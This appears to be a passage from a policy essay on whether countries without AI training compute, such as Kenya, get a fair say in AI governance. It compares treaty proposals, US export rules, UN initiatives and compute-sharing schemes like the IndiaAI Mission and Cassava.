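Hosting compute is also a strange basis for giving a state a say over AI. In 2023, one company's choice of site could decide whether a country belonged to the Compute North. That choice reflected customers, costs and export law, and had little to do with how many people a model would affect or how well the government represented them.

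One good reply to the charge of unfairness is that every state has territory, while very few have a frontier developer or a market as large as the European Union's. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite Png, among others, for the idea that compute governance could help states with no other way to enforce AI rules. Influence would be less unequal if any host state had some than if only the United States, China and the European Union did. But this helps only states that can attract the hardware, and small hosts have gained little power over training so far.

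### Do fewer parties make a better agreement?

Another defence of giving hosts the main say is practical, since a few states can reach an agreement more easily and inspectors have fewer places to visit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on both points in its draft treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty limits the number of states whose consent is needed to change the rules, so that it can adapt quickly.

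They also estimate that a data centre with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Ten sites with 100,000 chips each are therefore much easier to monitor than 10,000 sites with 100 each, although the total is the same. Spreading chips more evenly would improve distribution but make verification harder.

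The argument works for inspection but doesn't settle who should write the rules. Only a few countries build large airliners, yet nearly every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for all of them. Inspectors could concentrate on a dozen AI sites while a much larger group of governments decided what to look for. The larger group would take longer to agree, which is a real drawback if the danger is close.

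A strong argument against giving every state the same vote on binding rules is that equal votes achieve little if the states that control the hardware ignore the result. If the United States rejected a rule on frontier training, most frontier training would go unregulated. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) accept that some states may need extra influence because they may not take part otherwise, even if this makes governance less equitable and legitimate.

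It is a weaker argument for leaving states out, because enforcement doesn't always require chips. The United States can stop airlines from flying there if their home country doesn't meet ICAO standards, and China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet those standards. Trager and colleagues propose doing the same with AI, so a large importing country could help enforce the rules without hosting any training. Kenya's market is too small to have much effect alone. But *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* argues that southern countries and coalitions have often shaped international rules, and could also shape those on catastrophic AI risks.

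The reply about enforcement can also become circular. Kenya lacks the means to enforce a rule partly because the hardware and the companies are elsewhere. Denying it a voice for that reason would use the inequality Kenya is complaining about to justify that same inequality.

### Who benefits and who pays

In the 1990s, many writers expected the digital economy to depend on knowledge and creativity, which would let developing countries skip expensive infrastructure. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that AI has made factories, data centres and power grids important again. They worry that countries may now need such infrastructure to stay independent as regulators as well as to compete economically.

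*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, adds that poorer countries already contribute to AI without sharing fairly in the results. It describes low-paid workers who label data, and companies that test AI systems on people in countries with weaker legal protection. In 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling disturbing text to make ChatGPT safer. Kenya supplied this labour but had no AI chips in the 2023 census.

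A reflection on sharing compute, published by Duke University, describes how a lack of compute can further weaken a state's say over AI. Researchers and governments that can't afford compute can't build, test or audit AI systems. This makes it harder for them to show that a model trained abroad gives biased answers in their languages, and so to argue for a different rule.

People who prioritize preventing catastrophe reply that doing so benefits everyone. Suppose a training rule lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. In expectation, that saves about 550,000 of Kenya's roughly 55 million people and 180,000 of the Netherlands' roughly 18 million. If the risk is real and the rule works, Kenya gains more than a typical host country, even if it never receives a chip.

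This reply strongly counters the claim that non-hosts gain nothing from rules made by hosts, but it depends on estimates of risk that experts dispute and on the rule working as intended. It also doesn't address who should have a say over the rule. If Kenya has three times as many lives at stake as the Netherlands, that is a reason to give Kenya more say. And a rule aimed at preventing extinction would do little about biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs, which a southern government might reasonably give higher priority.

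Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt would also sacrifice useful AI capabilities. Poor countries would bear part of that loss, for instance where doctors are scarce and a better model would have helped. The treaty would allow exceptions for medical technology and other uses that its technical body considers safe, but the United States and China could each veto them.

Hosts can also point to the local burdens of data centres, which take up land, electricity and often water. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centres used 21 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban homes, though most of this was for ordinary computing rather than AI. Someone in Nairobi can use a model running in Dublin without bearing these burdens.

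These burdens justify compensating the host and giving it local control over permits, power prices and water, but not control over what a model may do to people in other countries. Hosts also accept them by choice, and many compete for data centres because they want the investment and tax revenue. Other countries have had less choice about the mines that supply the industry or the carbon emissions of its power stations.

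### When a lead becomes domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines domination as being subject to someone's power to interfere in your choices at will, whether or not they use it. A kind master still dominates a slave, because the slave's freedom depends on the master's mood. By this standard, a state that depends on foreign compute has a complaint even while the service is cheap and reliable.

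Michael Kwet (2019) makes a similar argument in *Digital colonialism*, using South Africa as his case. He argues that American companies control the software, hardware and networks the country uses, collect rent and data from it, and gain power over its economy, politics and culture. He compares the infrastructure of large technology companies to the railways that colonial powers built to carry raw materials to their ports.

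The comparison with colonialism is limited because colonial powers took territory by force, whereas South African firms can refuse to rent from Amazon and their government can regulate it. But refusing is expensive when there are few alternatives, and customers abroad have little protection. Foreign governments had no procedure for contesting the American order that suspended two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

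A lead in compute can also reinforce itself. A country with large clusters can run the experiments that make training cheaper, earn money from the resulting models and buy more chips. If it also writes the rules, it can use them to stop others from catching up. Sastry and colleagues support compute governance, but list the centralisation of power among the serious risks of designing it badly.

The usual defence of this concentration is that it makes everyone safer, because the few states that control the chips can deny them to a government or group that would use them recklessly. That may well be true, but it explains why the power is useful, not who can stop those states from misusing it. The arguments from small numbers, shared safety, local costs and the weakness of UN votes don't settle that question either.

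If the complaint is domination, countries also group differently than they do on the map of cloud regions. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates host training chips but depend on American companies and US export decisions, so they have more in common with Kenya than with the United States. If Kenya joined the Compute North, it would have more hardware and perhaps more income, but it would still need someone else's permission to buy the next generation of chips.

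### Three proposed regimes

A treaty could limit the hosts' power by giving other states rights that the hosts can't withdraw on their own. Trager and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, and O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) each propose an international regime that depends at least partly on control of chips. The proposals differ greatly in how much they offer states without training compute.

| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Scher and colleagues |
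|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Any willing state, perhaps starting with a small group | The United States and its democratic allies first, then most states that accept the terms | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible |
| Who decides | A board with both frontier and non-frontier states | Members negotiate the standards | The United States and China, each with a veto |
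| Who inspects | An international body audits governments, which inspect companies | International experts and other members | American and Chinese inspectors, alongside an international technical body |
| What non-hosts receive | Board seats, help with monitoring and access to safe AI | Cheap access to models, computing capacity, training or cash | Permission to buy and use chips under supervision |
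| What happens to outsiders | They may lose export markets and chip supplies | They lose access to frontier chips and software | They are normally refused chips and may face sanctions |

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits their oversight of aviation. A certified country would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. There is a precedent in Kyrgyzstan, where experts from ICAO and four countries helped to fix problems found in an aviation audit in 2016.

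This proposal does the most for procedural fairness because its board would include states without frontier AI, although it might follow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in reserving seats for the most advanced countries. Its trade rules are less favorable to those states, since certified countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified ones. If Kenya were uncertified, a Kenyan exporter could sell to certified countries only if any AI it used came from a certified country. Kenyan companies would therefore have a reason to prefer foreign AI until Kenya was certified.

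O'Keefe is more concerned with distribution. States that gain most from frontier AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. He wants the recipients "in the driver's seat" in deciding what they need. He acknowledges that some in the Global South feel that benefit-sharing programmes such as the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims.

O'Keefe's plan also limits what the richer members can safely give. A country that received a large cluster could leave the agreement and keep the chips, so he wants benefits that a departing member couldn't take with it and use to undermine the controls. Access to a model running in Virginia meets that condition because the provider can withdraw it. But that leaves the recipient dependent on the provider, so the plan can greatly improve distribution while making domination worse.

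The draft by Scher and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gives other states the least say. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the site, and either could refuse. Other governments could attend some of the Executive Council's discussions if invited, but couldn't vote unless the two founders admitted them as members.

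The limits are low enough to affect countries not regarded as AI powers. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Morocco's Toubkal supercomputer has the computing power of roughly 18 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, it could reach 10^22 operations in 16 days, so a Moroccan university planning a run that long would need written permission from Washington and Beijing. Under the thresholds of Trager and colleagues, Toubkal would be far too small to need a licence.

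Taiwan is an even starker case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but would struggle to sign an agreement, given its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material. Taiwan would then have heavy duties under an agreement it had no vote on.

The draft would restrict its two leading members more than anyone else. The United States would give up its lead, and the largest training programmes in both countries would stop. Poorer states could keep using existing models, but some of those were trained above the new limit, so the companies that own them would keep an advantage that no newcomer could legally match. The draft also allows less intrusive inspection of sites that are sensitive for national security, which its authors concede other states might see as unfair.

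*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines parts of these plans. It proposes barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. It also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project, and argues that this could be more legitimate than a project run by a company or a single state. That is plausible, but most of the world would be outside the project and depend on it.

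Of the three plans in the table, Trager and colleagues' best addresses the complaints about procedure and domination, because it gives non-hosts seats on the board and applies the same test to every country. O'Keefe's best addresses the complaint about distribution. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, their draft may still help non-hosts most, but those states would have to trust two governments that don't trust each other.

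### The AI Diffusion Rule as a test

In January 2025 the United States, the leading host of compute and supplier of chips, issued a rule that set terms for everyone else. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the rule covered sales of the most powerful chips in every country, as well as where advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, could be stored. Eighteen allies were exempt from the caps on chip imports, which applied to most other countries.

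The capped countries included rich ones such as Switzerland, Israel and Singapore, as well as 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, India, and nearly all of Africa and Latin America. Each had the same basic cap, about 50,000 H100s over three years, whatever its population. That came to one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg.

The cap would mainly have affected countries rich or ambitious enough to want large clusters. Cassava's plan for five African countries involves only 12,000 GPUs, so most low-income states would never have reached their limit. Chip prices limited the poorest countries much more than American law did.

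Other governments had no vote on the rule. The Commerce Department issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented, and then accepted comments for 120 days. Foreign governments could submit comments, as companies could, or lobby through diplomats. A government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. This let it bargain over its own treatment but gave it no say over the system as a whole.

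On the day of the announcement, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned that the rule limited some EU countries, and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest. Poland, one of the capped countries, also objected. They all objected to the group some EU countries had been put in, but didn't challenge the idea that Washington should sort the world into groups.

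The Trump administration dropped the rule before most of it applied. Opposition from Nvidia and a change of government contributed to that decision, and foreign complaints may have too. The capped states had no way to appeal the rule, and they had no way to appeal the new licensing rules Washington introduced in November 2026 either. The rule fails badly on procedure and domination. Its defenders could answer that it kept dangerous technology from hostile states. That bears on whether the policy was wise, but it doesn't explain why Poland and India had no say in it.

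### What southern governments have asked for

Southern governments have made all three complaints, though they usually ask for more than a share of control over training runs. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, met with China in Havana in September 2023. In their declaration, they rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries and said that states dominant in information technology should not use that position to contain the development of others. These objections are close to Kwet's, though worded more diplomatically.

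In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity, which China had proposed and more than 140 countries sponsored. It calls for helping developing countries through training, shared knowledge and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, and for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The business provision suits China, the main target of American export controls, at least as well as it suits countries that want to buy chips freely.

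The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted that September, deals with both distribution and procedure. It supports affordable computing resources for developing countries and asks the UN Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. It also commits governments to a regionally balanced scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all states. A resolution of August 2025 set up both bodies, neither of which can order a country to stop a training run, and scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

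The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets out African governments' priorities in five areas: gaining the benefits of AI, reducing its risks, building skills and infrastructure, attracting investment and cooperating internationally. This suggests that poorer countries want a role in making AI safe as well as access to it.

In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. The United States, which has most of the world's training compute, took the opposite view. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

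India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit in the Bletchley series held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The charter aims to widen access to basic AI resources, but it is voluntary and non-binding, so states that host compute could endorse it without giving anyone else a say over what they train.

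## What would give states without training compute a larger part?

A Kenyan university that can't afford chips lacks access to compute, while a Kenyan regulator that wants a say over models trained in Texas lacks authority, meaning the power to make a developer follow a rule. Governments can subsidise computing time at home, share machines with their neighbours or through the United Nations, or look for influence that doesn't depend on hosting chips.

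### India pays part of the bill

India was already in the Compute North in 2023 because of a single cloud region, but researchers can't always afford the chips in their own country. The IndiaAI Mission pays part of their bill. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion at the time.

Companies bid to supply the chips, and approved users rent them through a government portal. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta among the 14 successful bidders. Their chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. The first round covered 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. By March 2026 the total had passed 38,000, according to a ministry statement in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI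 Mission*. Some of these may not have been running yet, because companies still had to buy chips after winning their bids.

After three rounds, the average lowest bid was nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour (roughly $1.30), and the lowest bid for an H100 was around 140. Users pay about 65 rupees, as Akshita Singh reports in *India's AI compute race*, so the subsidy covers a little over 40 per cent of the average price.

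Applicants get chips according to their eligibility, the hours they want and the subsidy they need, and large requests get an extra review. Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 came from government bodies, 76 from startups and small companies, and 36 from academics and students. Singh quotes a research manager at the Indian Institute of Science who fears that a first-come-first-served system would favour institutions that are good at writing proposals. A consultant at EY wants most of the chips to go to a few strong developers, because scale matters so much for frontier models.

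Neither of them mentions that many of the chips are idle, which now seems the more pressing problem. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. All 38,000 chips running without a break would supply that in ten days. Even if every hour were on an H100, at the speeds assumed earlier they would total about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, barely more than the EU threshold for a single model.

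The government lists its 20 foundation-model projects separately, so total use is probably higher. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to encourage the suppliers to sell spare capacity to customers anywhere, at commercial prices. In the next round, for another 10,000 chips, it will buy five years of computing time in advance. If it buys every hour at the current average price, this would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the mission's budget, before users paid anything back.

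The scheme also gives the Indian government some authority. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government will receive a small share of Sarvam, an Indian AI developer, in return for subsidised compute. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. A share that small can't outvote the other owners, but a government that pays for a developer's chips can attach conditions to the next allocation. The Indian government also has both territorial and nationality jurisdiction over a company like Yotta, while the Dutch government doesn't have both over Microsoft.

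None of this gives India any power over OpenAI or Google, and a smaller country would get much less from copying India's scheme. Kenya's economy is roughly a thirtieth the size of India's, so a scheme of the same relative size would offer about 1,300 chips. If they were all H100s in one cluster, they would need more than seven months to perform 10^25 operations.

### Sharing machines within a region

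Cassava's plan for five African countries is the best-known regional project on the continent but is well short of its headline figures. The company announced its Cape Town site in March 2025. More than a year later, ITWeb's *Cassava plans AI factory in Joburg, as Cape Town goes live* described the site as about to open. By November 2026 it had more than 2,000 GPUs, according to Bannier, in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*. That is about a sixth of the 12,000 planned and a twentieth of the 40,000 Cassava hopes to have by 2030.

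The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* reports that South Africa was due to receive about 3,000 GPUs before the project moved on to the other four countries. The project's 12,000 chips and their infrastructure will cost an estimated $720 million. A second South African site, in Johannesburg, has no confirmed opening date. *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* reports a September launch in Egypt but gives no chip count for the site.

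Even 2,000 modern GPUs are a large addition for Africa, whose known public machines have the computing power of about 31 H100s. If Cassava's chips are as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 145 days. Company executives told Bannier that their sites had filled up sooner than expected, a very different experience from India's, but they gave no usage figures and have an interest in showing strong demand. In a statement published by Zawya as *Cassava scales African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*, a South African research manager welcomed the site as a way to get more researchers using AI.

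This is regional pooling only in a loose sense. Cassava is a private company that decides where to build and rents chips to customers who can pay. A Kenyan researcher can rent chips in Cape Town, but the Kenyan government has no say over how Cassava allocates them or what other customers train. South Africa has territorial jurisdiction over the site. Cassava has its headquarters in Britain, and its backers include Nvidia, Google and an American government development agency.

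Since 2018, the EU and participating states have pooled money to buy supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. The EU pays about half the cost of the largest machines, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. They divide the computing time in roughly the same proportions. Researchers across the participating states can apply for time from the EU's share, and expert reviewers choose among the proposals.

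A government can therefore give its researchers access to a supercomputer without hosting one. Estonia and Iceland had no cloud region in the 2023 census, but both are partners in LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland. Several countries outside the EU also take part in EuroHPC, including Serbia and Turkey. Participating governments sit on its governing board and can set terms for using the machines, so they have some authority as well as access. But that authority covers only the shared machines, and the leading AI developers train elsewhere.

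African governments would find EuroHPC hard to copy because it depends on a large common budget. Building and running JUPITER, the German machine, costs about €500 million, while the African Union's entire annual budget has recently been around $600 million. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests looser "compute coalitions", in which interested countries combine their machines and expertise. One example it gives is Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Such projects cost far less than a supercomputer and suit countries that have good researchers but no chips for them to use.

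### What the United Nations has offered

UN proposals for sharing compute take two main forms, which can be combined. One is federated access, in which machines would stay with their owners in different countries and approved users would apply for time on them through a common system. The other is a fund that pays for computing time or equipment. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that would accept donated resources as well as cash and use some of them to provide shared computing for developers in countries without enough of their own. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, proposed linking regional hubs and shared compute with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026).

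News' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called in February 2026 for $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power. Cassava's estimate works out at $60,000 per installed GPU. At that price, the entire fund would buy 50,000 GPUs, or about 860 for each of the 58 countries the IMF classes as low-income developing countries. The real number would be lower because the fund would also pay for skills and data.

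In July, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that the UN would not set up the fund before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

| Scheme | Money | Chips announced | Chips reported in place |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion budget, over 40% of it for compute | Over 38,000, with 10,000 more planned | No separate figure |
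| Cassava, five countries | Up to $720 million needed | 12,000 | Over 2,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About €500 million | About 24,000 | About 24,000 |
| Proposed UN fund | $3 billion sought | None | None |

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, did not fill the gap. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. The main product was an 18-page summary, which the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. It notes calls for more investment in computing power but does not bind any government to provide it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the next co-chairs to work towards "common understandings" at the second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

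The co-chairs found broad agreement that unequal access to computing power affects which countries can govern AI, as well as which can develop it. They also agreed that countries need to build capacity, not just gain access, according to an abstract of the summary (UN Innovation Network, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Building capacity is closer to what southern governments demand than cheap chatbots are.

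EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) argues that universal access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on that access, is the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Governments were divided on whether to base AI rules on human rights, and said little about where they could agree on rules to protect peace and security. The access half of this prediction is reasonable, because rich countries can donate computing time without accepting limits on their own companies, and will probably agree to that more readily than to rules.

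The American government remains opposed to shared rules. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. In *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), Komaitis found both the United States and China reluctant to make collective commitments in Geneva. He quotes Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative as saying that such meetings have produced few lasting mechanisms for collective action.

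A new AI for Good Global Commission may do more for access. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the commission's members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, who could supply chips or computing time. But the commission has no regulatory role, and it gives seats to companies that governments might want to regulate while leaving out civil society groups.

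### A say without hosting

A treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention could give Kenya power over data centres in other countries. The convention reserves nine of the 41 seats on its Executive Council for African states, three of which normally go to the African countries with the largest chemical industries. Any member state can request a surprise inspection in another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours. Under a similar AI treaty, Kenya could have international inspectors sent to a data centre in Texas even if it owned no chips itself.

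No government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. The larger problem is that the United States would first have to join an AI treaty, which makes a seat on a verification body the least available of these remedies, although it is the strongest in principle.

Countries can set joint market rules without American consent. Kenya is too small to impose an expensive rule alone, but it could act with its neighbours. The table takes the earlier example of a rule that costs the developer $10 million a year and applies it to groups of countries.

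| Market | Share of world output (approximate) | Profit before the rule | Profit after the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kenya | 0.1% | $4 million | −$6 million |
| East African Community | 0.3% | $12 million | $2 million |
| African Union | 2.5% | $100 million | $90 million |

A developer would leave Kenya over a rule that it would accept from the whole African Union, but getting governments to adopt that rule is difficult. The East African Community has its own legislature and court, but its market would at best barely cover a developer's cost of complying. The African Union has a larger market but can't pass laws that apply directly in its member states. Its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, took nine years to collect the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

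Making rules cheaper to comply with would help small markets more than large ones. Chatham House reports that Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that work across countries. If shared paperwork cut the cost of complying with the Kenyan rule from $10 million to $3 million, the developer would make a $1 million profit in Kenya and have a reason to stay.

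Public procurement is an easier place to start, because a ministry can set conditions for what it buys without a new treaty or AI law. It is also weaker, because the developer would refuse any condition that cost more than the profit from the contracts. If the Kenyan government accounted for a tenth of the developer's Kenyan sales, that profit would be $400,000 a year. For African governments buying together at the same share, it would be $10 million. African governments have bought jointly before. In 2021 they ordered 220 million doses of a Covid vaccine through a task team led by Strive Masiyiwa, who also founded Cassava.

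Registers of data centres help more modestly, by showing governments which sites exist. Norway's register records who runs each site and roughly what it does. This is useful preparation for a state that may host training later, since officials can't enforce an audit rule at a site they don't know about.

States that host no training compute, such as Kenya, would have to rely on registers kept by other countries. If every host published the owner, location and power supply of each large site, Kenya could see which companies had enough hardware for a frontier training run and check their public claims. A register could also help investigators link the sites in a distributed run. Hosts have been reluctant to publish this much detail. The EU, for example, collects energy reports from individual data centres but publishes only totals. Even a complete public register would not give Kenya the power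 to act on what it learned.

### Own chips, rent them or just use AI?

Sceptics think poor countries should spend their money on something other than compute. In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects that over 40 per cent of the IndiaAI budget goes to compute, which global competition is already making cheaper. He argues that GPUs go out of date within a few years, while good data in India's many languages will remain scarce unless someone pays to collect it.

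At Cassava's cost of $60,000 per installed chip, a chip that lasts four years costs $1.71 for each hour of its life, before electricity, staff and interest. Renting one at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier is therefore cheaper than owning unless the owner can keep it busy more than two-thirds of the time. Operators in poor countries would need to keep chips even busier, because they pay more to borrow, according to Lokshin's cost model. India shows how hard it can be to find enough users, even with a large software industry and subsidised prices.

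Many of those users don't need a training cluster. The technology chief of one Indian company told Singh that the company mainly adapts and runs existing models, because building a large language model from scratch takes too much compute and data for many startups. Adapting and running models needs fewer chips, which a company can often rent abroad.

There is also some direct evidence that people in poor countries can gain from AI they don't host. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary-school students used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students who weren't offered a place, a large effect for so short a programme. Some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons rather than the chatbot, because the comparison group had no after-school classes.

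An experiment in Kenya was less encouraging. Otis and colleagues offered small-business owners advice from a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp and found no average effect on their performance. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15 per cent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. Using AI can help without any local chips, but the benefits depend on who uses it and for what. Neither trial compared spending on AI use with the same spending on chips, so the sceptics' stronger claim, that use is the better investment, rests mostly on costs.

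The usual reply is that using AI does not by itself give a state regulatory power. Foreign users of Fable 5 had no say when Washington ordered its suspension in June 2026, however much they relied on it. A country could adopt AI in every school and hospital and still have no influence over how developers train the next model. Greater dependence could even weaken its position by making it harder for its government to threaten to block the service.

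That reply is right about use but doesn't make a good case for buying chips. Owning 2,000 GPUs wouldn't have kept Fable 5 available either, and it wouldn't give a government authority over training in Texas. Kenya's experience with mobile money suggests that a state can gain some authority over foreign technology when a local company provides the service. M-Pesa, which lets people send money by phone, ran on imported equipment and was developed with money from the British company Vodafone, but Kenya's central bank could supervise it because a Kenyan company, Safaricom, offered it. Suri and Jack (2016) estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty.

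AI companies can serve Kenya without a local licence or office, so Kenya won't automatically gain the same control over them. It could require a local licence or office from companies that sell to banks, hospitals and public bodies, which are easier to supervise than individual users. That would give Kenya more authority over how AI is used in the country, but still very little over how it is trained.

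A small public cluster could support this kind of regulation. Fifty GPUs would cost about $3 million by Cassava's estimate, and Kenyan researchers could use them to test whether downloadable models give safe medical advice in Swahili. To test models that run only on a company's own servers, the researchers would need the company's cooperation rather than more chips. A ministry could make that cooperation a condition of buying the service.
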